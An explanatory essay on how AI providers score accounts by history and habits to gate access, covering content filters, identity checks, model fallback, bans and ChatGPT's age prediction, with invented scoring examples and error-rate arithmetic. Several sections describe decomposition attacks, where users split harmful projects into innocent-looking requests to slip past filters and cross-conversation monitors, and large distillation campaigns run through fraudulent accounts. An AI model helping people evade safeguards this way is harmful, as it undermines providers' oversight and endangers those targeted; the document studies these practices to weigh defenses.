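# Fairness and privacy costs of behavioral risk scoring to decide AI access

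## Risk scores, content filters and identity checks

Behavioral risk scoring is a way of deciding how far to trust an account based on its age, when and how its owner uses it, and whether anything in it has been flagged before. Card processors and corporate security teams already screen people this way. AI companies have adopted the method as their models have become useful for breaking into computer systems and for laboratory biology. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, treat some accounts as riskier than others. The owner of an account judged risky may get slower answers, a weaker model or a request for a passport, or in the worst case lose the account.

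A *behavioral risk score* uses an account's history and habits to estimate how likely its user is to belong to a group the provider wants to restrict. That group may be attackers, fraudsters or, in ChatGPT's age prediction, people under 18.

### What was asked, what kind of user, and who

When someone asks a model to find security holes in a piece of software, the provider can examine the request, the account or the person, using a different tool for each.

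A *content filter* is an automated request-level check, meaning that it judges a single request or conversation by its content. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, classifiers (programs trained to sort text into categories) run on every request to the company's Fable models. They look for offensive hacking techniques, much of biology and a narrow set of AI-development tasks. They also check the files and search results that the model reads, so a user can trigger one with text that somebody else wrote. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a two-tier filter. A fast classifier first decides whether a conversation touches on biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model determines what kind of risk the response poses and blocks the response if the risk is high.

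No content filter can distinguish a legitimate request from a malicious one if their wording and context are the same. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a developer about to patch a program or from someone planning to break into it.

A behavioral risk score is based on the account, so it provides some information that the text leaves out. The provider infers what kind of user someone probably is by comparing their behavior with how different kinds of users tend to behave. This inference can be wrong, because a user can resemble a group without belonging to it.

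An *identity check* verifies who a person is before or during service, a practice banks call *know-your-customer* (KYC). Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie; student cards, photocopies and digital driving licences do not count. A passport establishes its holder's name, face and date of birth, but not what they intend to do with an answer, so *trusted access* programs, which give vetted users capabilities that others do not get, usually require more information. Applicants to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* must also describe their security work and attest to the security controls they have in place.

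Companies combine these tools. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* describes "enhanced safety filters", a more sensitive setting of the company's detection models. Anthropic may turn this setting on for users who repeatedly break its rules, and turns it off after a period with few or no violations. With GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it considers higher risk. Those accounts are refused most "dual-use" cybersecurity work (work useful to both defenders and attackers) that the standard policy would typically allow. In both cases, the content of the request still matters, but the account's history determines how strictly the provider treats it.

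### From signal to action

Risk scores are built from *account-level signals*, which are facts about an account rather than a single request. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* lists how long an account has existed and the times of day when its owner is active. OpenAI's *Why am I receiving a 'Suspicious Activity Alert?'* lists logins from unexpected places or devices, sudden spikes in activity and an unusual number of simultaneous sessions. It also advises users whose restrictions persist to turn off any VPN, a service that hides where a connection comes from.

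Earlier flags can be signals too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, suggests that a developer could restrict a user who often triggers its safety monitors. The developer would then be judging the account partly by the output of a content filter, and any mistake the filter made would stay on the user's record.

Next, the provider combines the signals into a score and compares it with a *threshold*, the level at which it takes an *action*. Payment companies are the most open about this process. *Transaction risk prevention*, from the documentation of the large card processor Stripe, shows a sample record with a risk score of 92, a risk level of "highest" and an outcome of "blocked". Kagan's *Introducing behavior-based user risk scoring in Cloudflare One* describes a workplace security product that instead rates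 each user Low, Medium or High. A user who logs in from Seattle and then from Sydney minutes later is rated High. A user who does several risky things gets the rating of the riskiest one rather than a combined score.

OpenAI outlines the same steps for AI accounts. Accounts that reach defined biology or cybersecurity thresholds may go to deeper automated review and, in some cases, to a human reviewer. The card doesn't include weights or cut-off values, and OpenAI notes that thresholds and practices differ between products and will change.

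Because the real numbers are missing, this example uses invented ones. In it, a provider adds up the points below and restricts any account that reaches 3.

| Signal (invented) | Points | Nurse | Pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account under 30 days old | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Regular use after midnight | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Commercial VPN | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier flag | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **3** | **0** |

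The nurse works nights and uses her account, which she opened three weeks ago, on her breaks. She asks how a certain toxin affects the heart. Her score is 3, so the provider restricts her. The pharmacist, who has had an account for two years and uses it during office hours, asks the same question word for word and gets a full answer. The provider restricted the nurse because she is new and works nights, and the question did not affect either score.

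Whether she gets her answer depends on small design choices. If the provider used only the highest single signal, as Cloudflare's product does, she would score 2 and get her answer. If it still added the signals but raised the threshold to 4, she would also get through, but so would an older account whose only signal is an earlier flag. At a threshold of 2, it would restrict every account in its first month. On day 30, her account stops being new and her score falls to 1, so the restriction should lift automatically. But if the provider has recorded the restriction as an "earlier flag", her score will be 4 instead, and she will stay above the threshold for as long as the flag remains on file.

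The signals in this example are realistic, but the combination is a guess. OpenAI mentions account age and hours of use when discussing age prediction. Its published examples for cybersecurity enforcement concern conduct, such as repeated attempts to chain software exploits. Such conduct is better evidence of intent than working at night.

### The range of actions

Users may never notice some actions. OpenAI lists additional monitoring among its options, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company has expanded the context its monitoring systems take in for high-risk users.

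Users are more likely to notice when safety checks slow their service. In June 2026, OpenAI said on a help page that if automated systems identified a high volume of an account's recent biology or cybersecurity requests as potentially risky, every request from that account could face extra checks, whatever its subject. The checks were temporary, though new risky activity could extend them. OpenAI told users that a notice of such a check did not by itself mean they had broken the rules. By late July, the page was titled *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* and no longer included the passage on account-level checks. It is unclear whether OpenAI changed the practice or only its description.

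*Fallback* means answering a flagged request with a less capable model. When OpenAI released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it sent suspicious traffic to the older GPT-5.2. It made this decision partly at the account level, though OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a plan to move to request-level checks in most cases. Anthropic applies fallback on Fable to individual requests. It reruns a blocked message on one of its Opus models and labels the answer with that model's name, and the user can switch back. Some requests, such as attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning, get no fallback.

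A provider can also suspend access to a model temporarily. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* covers the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may cut off access to the affected models, and a customer who wants it back before a seven-day period ends must contact support. If the customer labels each end user with a separate identifier, OpenAI can cut off one person, after human review and warnings. Without those labels, it may cut off the whole organization, including people who did nothing unusual.

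Stricter measures include a demand for identity documents and, at the extreme, suspension or a ban. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained staff who read conversations flagged for suspected violence in context before they decide. A ban can extend to the same person's other accounts. A whole organization can also lose service. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* mentions organizations on hold for "unusual activity" whose individual members remain in good standing. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and concedes that its automated systems may flag some valuable defensive work.

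### How a score leads to an identity check, and how a check clears a score

A high score can lead a provider to ask for identity documents. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson who in April 2026 described identity checks as a response to "a small number of cases" in which activity pointed to fraud or abuse. The company gave a milder description two months later. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users*, the checks apply to accounts that Anthropic has flagged but not banned, and they give those users a way to appeal. The two descriptions are compatible. A nurse whose account was flagged would probably see the request as both an accusation and a chance to appeal.

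Customers can face extra checks on grounds much weaker than suspicion of abuse. One sample setting in Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules* triggers an extra authentication step for every new customer whose payment method supports it.

Verification can also end scoring or restore access. *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once an adult has proved their age. OpenAI let accounts that had lost access to GPT-5.3-Codex regain it by joining the trusted access program, for which individual users verified their identity.

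A passport can replace age prediction because it records the age being estimated, but it cannot replace a misuse score, which estimates intention. An identity check still adds accountability, because the provider knows whom to exclude or report, and a person who has given a real name has more to lose. That is a reason to lower the score, but it does not rule out misuse, so companies still place conditions on verified users. Members of Anthropic's cyber program, for example, remain bound by the full usage policy, and Anthropic may narrow or withdraw their access later.

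### Counting the mistakes

Any system that flags people will flag some legitimate users and miss some misusers. With two attackers added to the nurse and the pharmacist, the invented points system produces all four possible outcomes.

| | Provider flags the account | Provider does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| **Misuser** | *True positive*: an attacker with a new account and an earlier flag (5 points) | *False negative*: an attacker who bought a two-year-old account and works office hours (0 points) |
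| **Legitimate user** | *False positive*: the night-shift nurse (3 points) | *True negative*: the pharmacist (0 points) |

The *false positive rate* is the share of legitimate users whom the provider flags. An ordinary customer can use it to estimate their chance of being wrongly flagged. *Precision* is the share of flagged users who are misusers, so a reviewer can use it to estimate the chance that a flagged account belongs to one. The two are easy to confuse, but a false positive rate of 1 percent does not mean that 99 percent of flagged users are misusers.

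Company statements often give neither figure. OpenAI expected its rerouting to affect "a very small portion of traffic", but that is a share of all traffic, and it could be tiny even if nearly everyone rerouted were legitimate. Anthropic mentions false positive rates but doesn't publish them on the same page. It lists biology among the categories where the rates were lowest as of September 2026. In those categories it charges for requests that its filter refuses before any output, so a biologist whose request is refused by mistake still pays for it.

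Calculating precision from a false positive rate also requires the *base rate*, the share of all users who belong to the group the provider is looking for, such as misusers. Teenagers make up a sizeable share of a popular chatbot's users, but people planning a cyberattack are presumably a tiny share. When the group is that small, most of the users the provider flags can be legitimate even if the false positive rate is low.

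## The case for judging the account as well as the request

The argument for scoring accounts has four steps:

1. Some requests are harmless from one person and harmful from another.
2. People can split a harmful project into many requests that each look innocent.
3. An account's history carries information about what its user intends.
4. A provider that acts on this information can restrict a few people and relax its limits for the rest.

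If all of this is true, a provider that looks only at requests misses some misusers and blocks some legitimate users whom it could have identified by also looking at the account. There is good published evidence that requests can be ambiguous and that people split up harmful projects. The evidence that an account's history reveals intent is much weaker, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a measurement of how much legitimate users gain.

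### Requests that depend on who asks

The request "find vulnerabilities in my code" can come from a program's owner or an intruder, so a provider that applies one policy to both will either help the intruder or frustrate the owner. OpenAI concedes that restrictions meant to prevent harm have "historically created friction for good-faith work".

Biology has the same problem. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report covering December 2025 to August 2026, describes a user who had Claude draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The application proposed research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, and the genes they use to disable a host's defences. The findings would be equally useful for weakening a virus and for strengthening one. Anthropic's classifiers allowed the request, partly because the application was explicitly about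 weakening the virus. After this case and two others involving toxins, the company concluded that safe access to such material would require "account and institutional signals to verify user legitimacy".

This step holds for a narrower range of requests than OpenAI's example suggests. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, people can still use Opus 5 to scan source code for vulnerabilities, but requests to write a working exploit or scan a compiled program may fall back to an older model. Organizations in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program can get Opus 5 with fewer of these restrictions, but users outside it can still ask a question very close to OpenAI's ambiguous one.

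Knowing who is asking also doesn't establish how the answer will be used. The people in Anthropic's biology cases were working scientists, and the company does not assert that they intended harm. It points out that the Soviet weapons program Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. Affiliations can also be fake. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* describes two influence campaigns that hid behind invented journalists and a think tank.

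### Projects in pieces

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes *direct harm*, where a single message is enough to carry out a harmful aim, from a *decomposition attack*, where the user splits the aim across many smaller requests. In such a series, an AI agent typically does some lesser harm, such as taking credentials, several requests before the one that achieves the aim. A provider that watches the whole series therefore has a chance to step in early.

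Monitoring requests across conversations helps only partly. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) gave a simulated attacker access to weaker models as well as a strong one, and let the defender track queries across separate conversations. Decomposition, which splits a harmful task into smaller requests, worked better for the attacker than the best available jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to break its rules. A monitor built for the study to look for clusters of harmful requests across conversations reduced misuse, but decomposition could still often defeat it.

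The largest real example involves *distillation*, which means training one AI model on another's answers. AI companies routinely distill their own models, but in February 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude without authorization. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

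One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with transparent reasoning, a request any office worker might send. Anthropic recognized a campaign because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Some may have been used much more heavily, but a provider that scored each account separately could have found little wrong with many of them. DeepSeek's accounts stood out when Anthropic compared them with one another, because they shared payment methods and sent traffic in coordinated bursts.

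The copying has since grown. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a similar effort, which the company first saw in early July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning.

In these cases the victim is the AI company itself. Avis (2026), in *Papers at the Front Door*, a personal newsletter, cites a journalist's observation that the companies' most obvious interest in stopping distillation is protecting their lead. That is a fair reason to be wary of treating copying as typical misuse, but Anthropic's threat report describes similar cases that harmed outsiders. One studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on its dating apps, and they talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The instructions read like those for an ordinary role-play app, and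 no single exchange revealed the deception or the charges. Claude also refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from a group building tools to spy on Iranians, but Anthropic's safeguards did less well when the group broke the work into smaller sessions. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reports the same pattern at OpenAI, where Russian-speaking users who couldn't get malware by asking directly sought coding help one step at a time.

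All of this is a strong reason to look beyond the single request, but a weaker reason to score people's habits. A provider can notice that a thousand prompts serve one purpose by comparing their content, and that hundreds of accounts work together by comparing the accounts. Neither requires knowing whether a user is new or active at night.

### Does history reveal intent?

An account's history includes both what its user has done, such as asking for malware, and the circumstances of use, such as the account's age. The published evidence is mostly about what users have done.

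In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and gave each a risk score from 0 to 100. The best marker of a dangerous user was a request for help with *lateral movement*, or spreading from one compromised computer to others on the same network. The 54 users who asked for this help had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

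More general traits were much less informative. Technical skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, and the number of different attack techniques had one of 0.27, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Whether someone used the chat window, the API or a coding tool made no significant difference. The contrast is partly due to how the risk score is built, since it draws on classifiers that read content. Still, the result supports judging people by what they ask for.

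Guru and colleagues do not report account age or hours of use. Their sample also contains only banned accounts, so it cannot show how misusers differ from other users. A provider needs that comparison before it can treat a trait as a warning sign. Suppose, hypothetically, that 40 percent of misusers have accounts less than a month old. If only 10 percent of legitimate users do, new accounts are four times as common among misusers, and account age is a useful clue. If 40 percent of legitimate users do too, which could happen after a popular launch, account age does not help identify misusers. Statisticians call the ratio of these two percentages the *likelihood ratio*. It is 4 in the first case and 1 in the second.

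Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published such a comparison for account age or hours of use, or any other evidence that these measures predict misuse. The companies may have internal data showing that the measures do.

Account details are a warning sign in some cases of misuse but not in others. The account behind the orthopoxvirus application was newly created and had a randomly generated email address. But a group in Russia opened its accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 and didn't start using Claude to develop an attack-drone swarm until mid-May. A rule against accounts under 30 days old, like the one that caught the night-shift nurse, would have missed them. The group used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work.

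The person using an account may also not be the one who earned its good record. One political hacker worked for a month using only API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activity appeared under those customers' names. A score based on history would give such a hacker credit for the customer's good behavior. If the provider later flagged the account, the flag would go on the customer's record.

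### How the companies found misusers

Some threat reports offer another test because they describe what first exposed a misuser or linked a group of accounts. The table lists cases from Anthropic, plus OpenAI's August 2026 report on a Russian influence campaign.

| Case | What exposed it | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application to make a virus more transmissible | A biology classifier blocked a request | Content |
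| Russian influence campaign (OpenAI) | AI-generated social media posts | Content |
| About 70 fake news sites run by a French agency | Sites published near-identical articles within three minutes | Coordination |
| Copying by DeepSeek | Shared payment methods and synchronized traffic | Coordination |
| Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic | Outside investigators sent a tip | Outside tip |
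| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | OpenAI sent a tip about repeat offenders on its own service | Outside tip, based on history |

Of the six cases here, only the Kenyan one started from someone's history, and that history was earlier misuse. None started from a new account or odd hours.

Account details seem to matter more once an investigation is under way. Anthropic found a second group of accounts behind a Chinese surveillance operation because they shared infrastructure with the first. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) notes that the banned users wrote in Simplified Chinese and connected through VPNs. These details help describe a group already caught producing political comments and cartoons, but they would be a terrible way to find one because they also fit a vast number of innocent people.

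Anthropic does act directly on account signals in one area. When it sees signs that someone is reselling Claude, or using it from a country Anthropic doesn't serve, it can demand proof of identity, and it bans accounts that don't provide it. These signals are closely tied to the offence. A connection from an unsupported country is good evidence that the user is there, whereas late-night use is at best very indirect evidence of a planned attack.

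The closest thing to a success rate comes from Anthropic's biology team, which searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most of the efforts found through this institutional signal were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for harm.

These reports can't show how often account history helps overall, because Anthropic picked its cases for being notable and novel and describes many of them only as the result of "internal investigations". Account history could help more often in routine bans that are never published. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources as its sources, but doesn't say how much each contributes.

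### Fewer false alarms for everyone else

The last step is the most attractive to users. OpenAI says trust-based access reduces friction for defenders, and Anthropic says it is trying to block fewer legitimate requests, partly by "factoring in a range of account trust signals". Neither company gives a figure for the effect.

The claim is plausible. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a provider receives 1,000 legitimate security requests a day and its filter wrongly blocks 5 percent of them. The provider then trusts the accounts that send 900 of those requests and relaxes the filter for them, so that it wrongly blocks only 1 percent of their requests. It could leave the filter unchanged for everyone else or make it stricter.

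| Policy | Blocked, trusted accounts | Blocked, other accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same filter for everyone | 45 of 900 | 5 of 100 | 50 |
| Relaxed for trusted accounts only | 9 of 900 | 5 of 100 | 14 |
| Relaxed for trusted, stricter for others | 9 of 900 | 20 of 100 | 29 |

Under the strictest policy in the table, false alarms still fall from 50 to 29, so the provider can truthfully report that legitimate users are better off on average. But a legitimate user without a trusted account is now four times as likely to be blocked. If the provider instead relaxes its filter for trusted accounts without tightening it for others, no legitimate user is worse off, though more misuse may get through from trusted accounts.

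How many misusers get the relaxed filter depends on whether an account's history reveals intent. If misusers were as likely as other users to have trusted accounts, nine out of ten would get it. Trust based on vetting or a long record of legitimate security work should exclude more of them. It is less clear that trust based on an account's age would, because little has been published on it.

### Would misusers just go elsewhere?

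The main objection to this argument is displacement. People who lose access can often return through another account, switch to another company's model, or download an open-weight model and run it without a provider watching.

Account bans do not always stop misuse. Anthropic banned the operator of a platform serving virologists in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. A contractor used Claude to design a phone-surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, and banning the account stopped the design work but not the finished system, which runs on local models. Users who keep their access may also use several providers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that misusers increasingly combined several models. The hacker who raided South Korean banks in 2026 used a free Chinese tool alongside Claude Code, according to Avis. Investigators traced him through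 files he had left open on the internet, and Avis argues that an identity register would have done no better.

The usual reply is that switching models takes effort, and the replacement may be worse. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu in mammals ended up using only Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers on stronger ones blocked the work. Anthropic estimates that the weaker models gave mainly clerical help. The Chinese company Zhipu gave up trying to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model and turned to models whose safeguards it thought were weaker. So pushing users to other models can reduce harm even if it doesn't stop them. But Anthropic credits both results to safeguards on the models, and neither shows that scoring accounts would have the same effect.

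Account bans probably deter some people with little money or patience. OpenAI has also tried to make it harder for banned users to return. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI banned the accounts of scammers in the Cambodian city of Poipet and blocked new registrations. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published figures on how many banned misusers give up.

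Well-funded misusers can absorb the loss of banned accounts. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. An ordinary customer has one account, often with months of work in it, and no plan for losing it.

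## Age prediction from account history and habits

ChatGPT's age prediction is the clearest public case of an AI company scoring people by how long they have had an account and how they use it. The system estimates whether an account's owner is under 18. OpenAI has published more about the system's signals and effects than about its own misuse scores, but it does not appear to have published how often the system mistakes an adult for a minor.

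### Why OpenAI began estimating age

Children can enter a false date of birth when a service asks for one. In 2025 that weakness became a legal problem for OpenAI. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* describes a wave of news stories and lawsuits that accused chatbots of playing a role in teenage suicides. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT could ask to see your ID* describes the high-profile case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose family alleges that ChatGPT contributed to his death.

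In September 2025, OpenAI announced its plan in *Building towards age prediction*, arguing that ChatGPT should answer a 15-year-old differently from an adult. It would send users it identified as under 18 to a version that blocks graphic sexual content and, in rare cases of acute distress, might involve the police. If it was not confident about someone's age, it would treat them as under 18 and let adults prove their age. OpenAI acknowledged that it was putting teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that asking for ID in some cases or countries was "a privacy compromise for adults" but "a worthy tradeoff".

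Legal pressure on OpenAI and other companies has kept growing. Fortune (2025) reported that the US Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into how chatbots interact with minors. Panzer (2026), in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, counted seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI in 2025 over psychological harm. By October 2026 there were at least a dozen over delusions, self-harm or suicide, not all of them about minors. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that in August 2026 a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram. The lawsuits against OpenAI are allegations, but they give the company good reason to worry more about failing to identify a teenager than about wrongly restricting an adult.

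OpenAI also had a commercial reason to predict users' ages. In October 2025 Altman said that ChatGPT would soon produce erotica for verified adults. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* argued that this made age checks that work at scale urgent. Age prediction, like misuse scoring, therefore came with the promise that restricting some users would let the company relax its limits for the rest. But in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), OpenAI shelved the erotic "adult mode" indefinitely, which left adults with age prediction but without the most prominent freedom it was meant to allow.

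### The signals and what they change

When OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on January 20, 2026, it named four signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is typically active, usage patterns over time, and the user's stated age. As of November 2026, its help page also lists the general topics a user talks about. Topics come from the content of conversations, so the system no longer relies only on facts about the account. This may well make it more accurate, since talking about homework is probably better evidence of youth than late-night use. OpenAI does not publish the weight of any signal or the score at which it acts.

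According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users enter the teen version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18. The estimate can therefore override a user's claim to be 30, but not a claim to be 16.

The January announcement kept the original plan's rule that OpenAI defaults to the safer version when it is unsure of someone's age or has incomplete information. Taken literally, this rule would put nearly every new adult customer in the teen version, because a new account has almost no history. OpenAI evidently does not apply it that way, but it has not explained how much doubt triggers the default. The November help page does not include the rule.

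The teen version of ChatGPT limits graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, and content that promotes extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting. ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026, adds reminders to take breaks and homework reminders that steer users towards guided study. The account stays active and shows no ads. An adult whom OpenAI wrongly places in the teen version can still get help with a tax return, but a novelist might have trouble roleplaying a violent scene.

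OpenAI can also move a user to the teen version after years in the adult one, because it keeps updating its predictions until the user verifies their age. If a new prediction suggests that an adult account may belong to a minor, the company can move the account and send its owner an email and a prompt to verify their age. It can also move accounts from the teen version to the adult one based on new predictions.

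### When adults cannot verify their age

In January, OpenAI promised that users wrongly placed in the teen version would "always have a fast, simple way" to restore their access with a selfie through the verification company Persona. By November, the help page opened with a warning that verification was not available for every account. A fault in the mobile apps also showed the "Verify age" option to people who could not use it. To check their eligibility, users had to open the verification page in a web browser and see whether Persona's process started.

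On the November page, OpenAI still promises that adults can verify their age "at any time" if an updated prediction has moved them out of the adult version. Everyone else must check whether verification is available to them, so an adult whom OpenAI put in the teen version from the start may have no way to prove their age. OpenAI gives an email address for objections but does not explain the difference in treatment or say how many accounts it affects.

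Where verification is available, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. In January, OpenAI said that age prediction would reach the European Union "in the coming weeks", but Notebookcheck found the same line still on the help page after an update on August 18. By November, the line was gone and the page included instructions for verification in Italy.

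### What the error figures cover

The best-known error figure comes from a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, OpenAI's system was "at one point" misidentifying minors as adults about 12 percent of the time. Around 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week, so that rate would mean about 12 million minors misidentified as adults. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

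The 12 percent figure is a false negative rate, the share of minors the system misses. It does not show what share of adults the system mistakes for minors. A system that catches 88 percent of minors could misjudge very few adults or many.

Suppose ChatGPT has 900 million adult users and 100 million under 18, and the system correctly identifies 88 million of the minors. The error rates for adults in this table are invented.

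| Adults mistaken for minors | Number of adults | Share of users predicted to be minors who really are |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 million | 91% |
| 5% | 45 million | 66% |
| 10% | 90 million | 49% |

All three rows are consistent with the Journal's figure. In the last row, an account the system predicts to be a minor's is slightly more likely to belong to an adult. The real share of minors among these accounts could be even lower, because many teenagers give their true age at sign-up, leaving the system only the harder cases.

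If OpenAI restricted accounts on weaker evidence, it would miss fewer minors but mistake more adults for minors. It could therefore lower the 12 percent without getting any better at telling the two groups apart.

In December 2025, Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the company was testing in selected countries whether its system could identify teenagers without misidentifying adults, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT plans to launch adult mode in early 2026*. OpenAI does not appear to have released the results. It could estimate how often the system misidentifies adults by running it on a sample of users it had already confirmed were adults, with their permission. Counting successful appeals would miss some errors, since some adults cannot verify their age and others refuse.

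There is clear evidence that age prediction mistakes adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes complaints from "more than a few" adult subscribers placed in the teen version. Some objected less to the restrictions than to having to verify their age with a selfie. One called the system a "great way to force people to upload selfies", and another threatened to cancel their subscription if OpenAI asked for one. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) reports that YouTube's similar system has wrongly flagged "countless" adults' accounts. These reports don't establish how often the error occurs, because people whom the system judged correctly have little reason to post about it, and some adults in the teen version may never have noticed.

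### A test with adult accounts

In the most detailed outside test, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the children's media organization Common Sense Media, checked whether age prediction would miss teenagers. It set up several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. According to the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers then sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 new chats over seven days, during and after school hours. They wrote as young teenagers would, about starting puberty, locker combinations, middle-school homework and needing lifts from their parents. Eventually they said outright that they were 13.

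OpenAI never moved any of the accounts to the teen version or asked for proof of age. ChatGPT had acknowledged in its replies that the user was 13, but the system that assigns accounts did not act on this. This seems inconsistent with a rule of choosing the safer version when in doubt.

The test used a handful of accounts, all based in the San Francisco Bay Area, and lasted a week, which may be too short for a system that relies on usage patterns over time. The results cannot confirm or refute the 12 percent figure. They also provide little evidence about how often the system misclassifies adults, because one that fails to flag a self-declared 13-year-old may still classify an adult who keeps unusual hours as a minor.

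If the system needs more history, teenagers will go without protection while it accumulates. The institute saw signs of a similar delay in ChatGPT's alerts to parents. Testers posing as teenagers in crisis wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts, for up to an hour at a time, and no parent got an alert. The assessment produced only four alerts, all from accounts with weeks of such conversations. OpenAI responded that a parent's and a teenager's accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. That could explain some of the failures, but the institute had linked some of the accounts for longer.

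### Losing features or losing the account

Anthropic allows only adults to use Claude, so it has no teen version for users who seem too young. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* explains that the company disables accounts when it detects signs that a minor is using them. The owner receives an email with a link to Yoti, an age verification company, and gets the account back after passing a check. Yoti can estimate age from a selfie, examine an identity document or accept proof of age from its own app. Anthropic does not list the signs it looks for or report how often it wrongly flags adults or misses minors.

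| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Adult mistaken for a minor | Keeps the account but loses some content and features | Loses the account until an age check succeeds |
| Minor mistaken for an adult | Uses the adult version | Uses a service meant only for adults |
| Way back for an adult | Persona, where available | Yoti, through a link in the email |

A mistaken age prediction can do much more harm to an adult on Claude, where it can interrupt work unrelated to sensitive content, although a quick check would fix it. ChatGPT's penalty is milder but could last longer, because an adult who cannot verify their age might have to wait for the system to revise its prediction.

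The size of the penalty should also affect how sure a company needs to be. Let *p* be the probability that an account belongs to a minor, *M* the harm of missing a minor and *A* the harm of restricting an adult. Restricting the account does less expected harm than leaving it alone when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *A*, or equivalently *p* > *A* / (*A* + *M*).

Suppose that missing a minor is four times as harmful as putting an adult in a teen version, so *M* is 4 and *A* is 1. The company should restrict an account whenever the probability that it belongs to a minor is above 20 percent, and up to four in five of the people it restricts at that cut-off will be adults. If it disables accounts instead, and this harms an adult as much as missing a minor harms a child, *A* is also 4 and the cut-off rises to 50 percent. An account with a 30 percent chance of belonging to a minor should therefore be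 moved to the teen version but not disabled.

This gives OpenAI a reasonable defence of its cautious default, as long as the restriction is mild and easy to undo. The defence is weaker for adults who cannot verify their age, because the harm to them lasts longer. The defence also depends on how well the teen version protects teenagers. The institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 even after the launch.

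Checking everyone's documents would avoid many of these guesses, but it would burden every adult. Fortune (2026) describes critics' fears that online age checks could cut people off from news and health information and make it harder to speak anonymously. Age prediction spares most adults that check and concentrates the burden on those it misjudges. Without a published error rate, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many there are.

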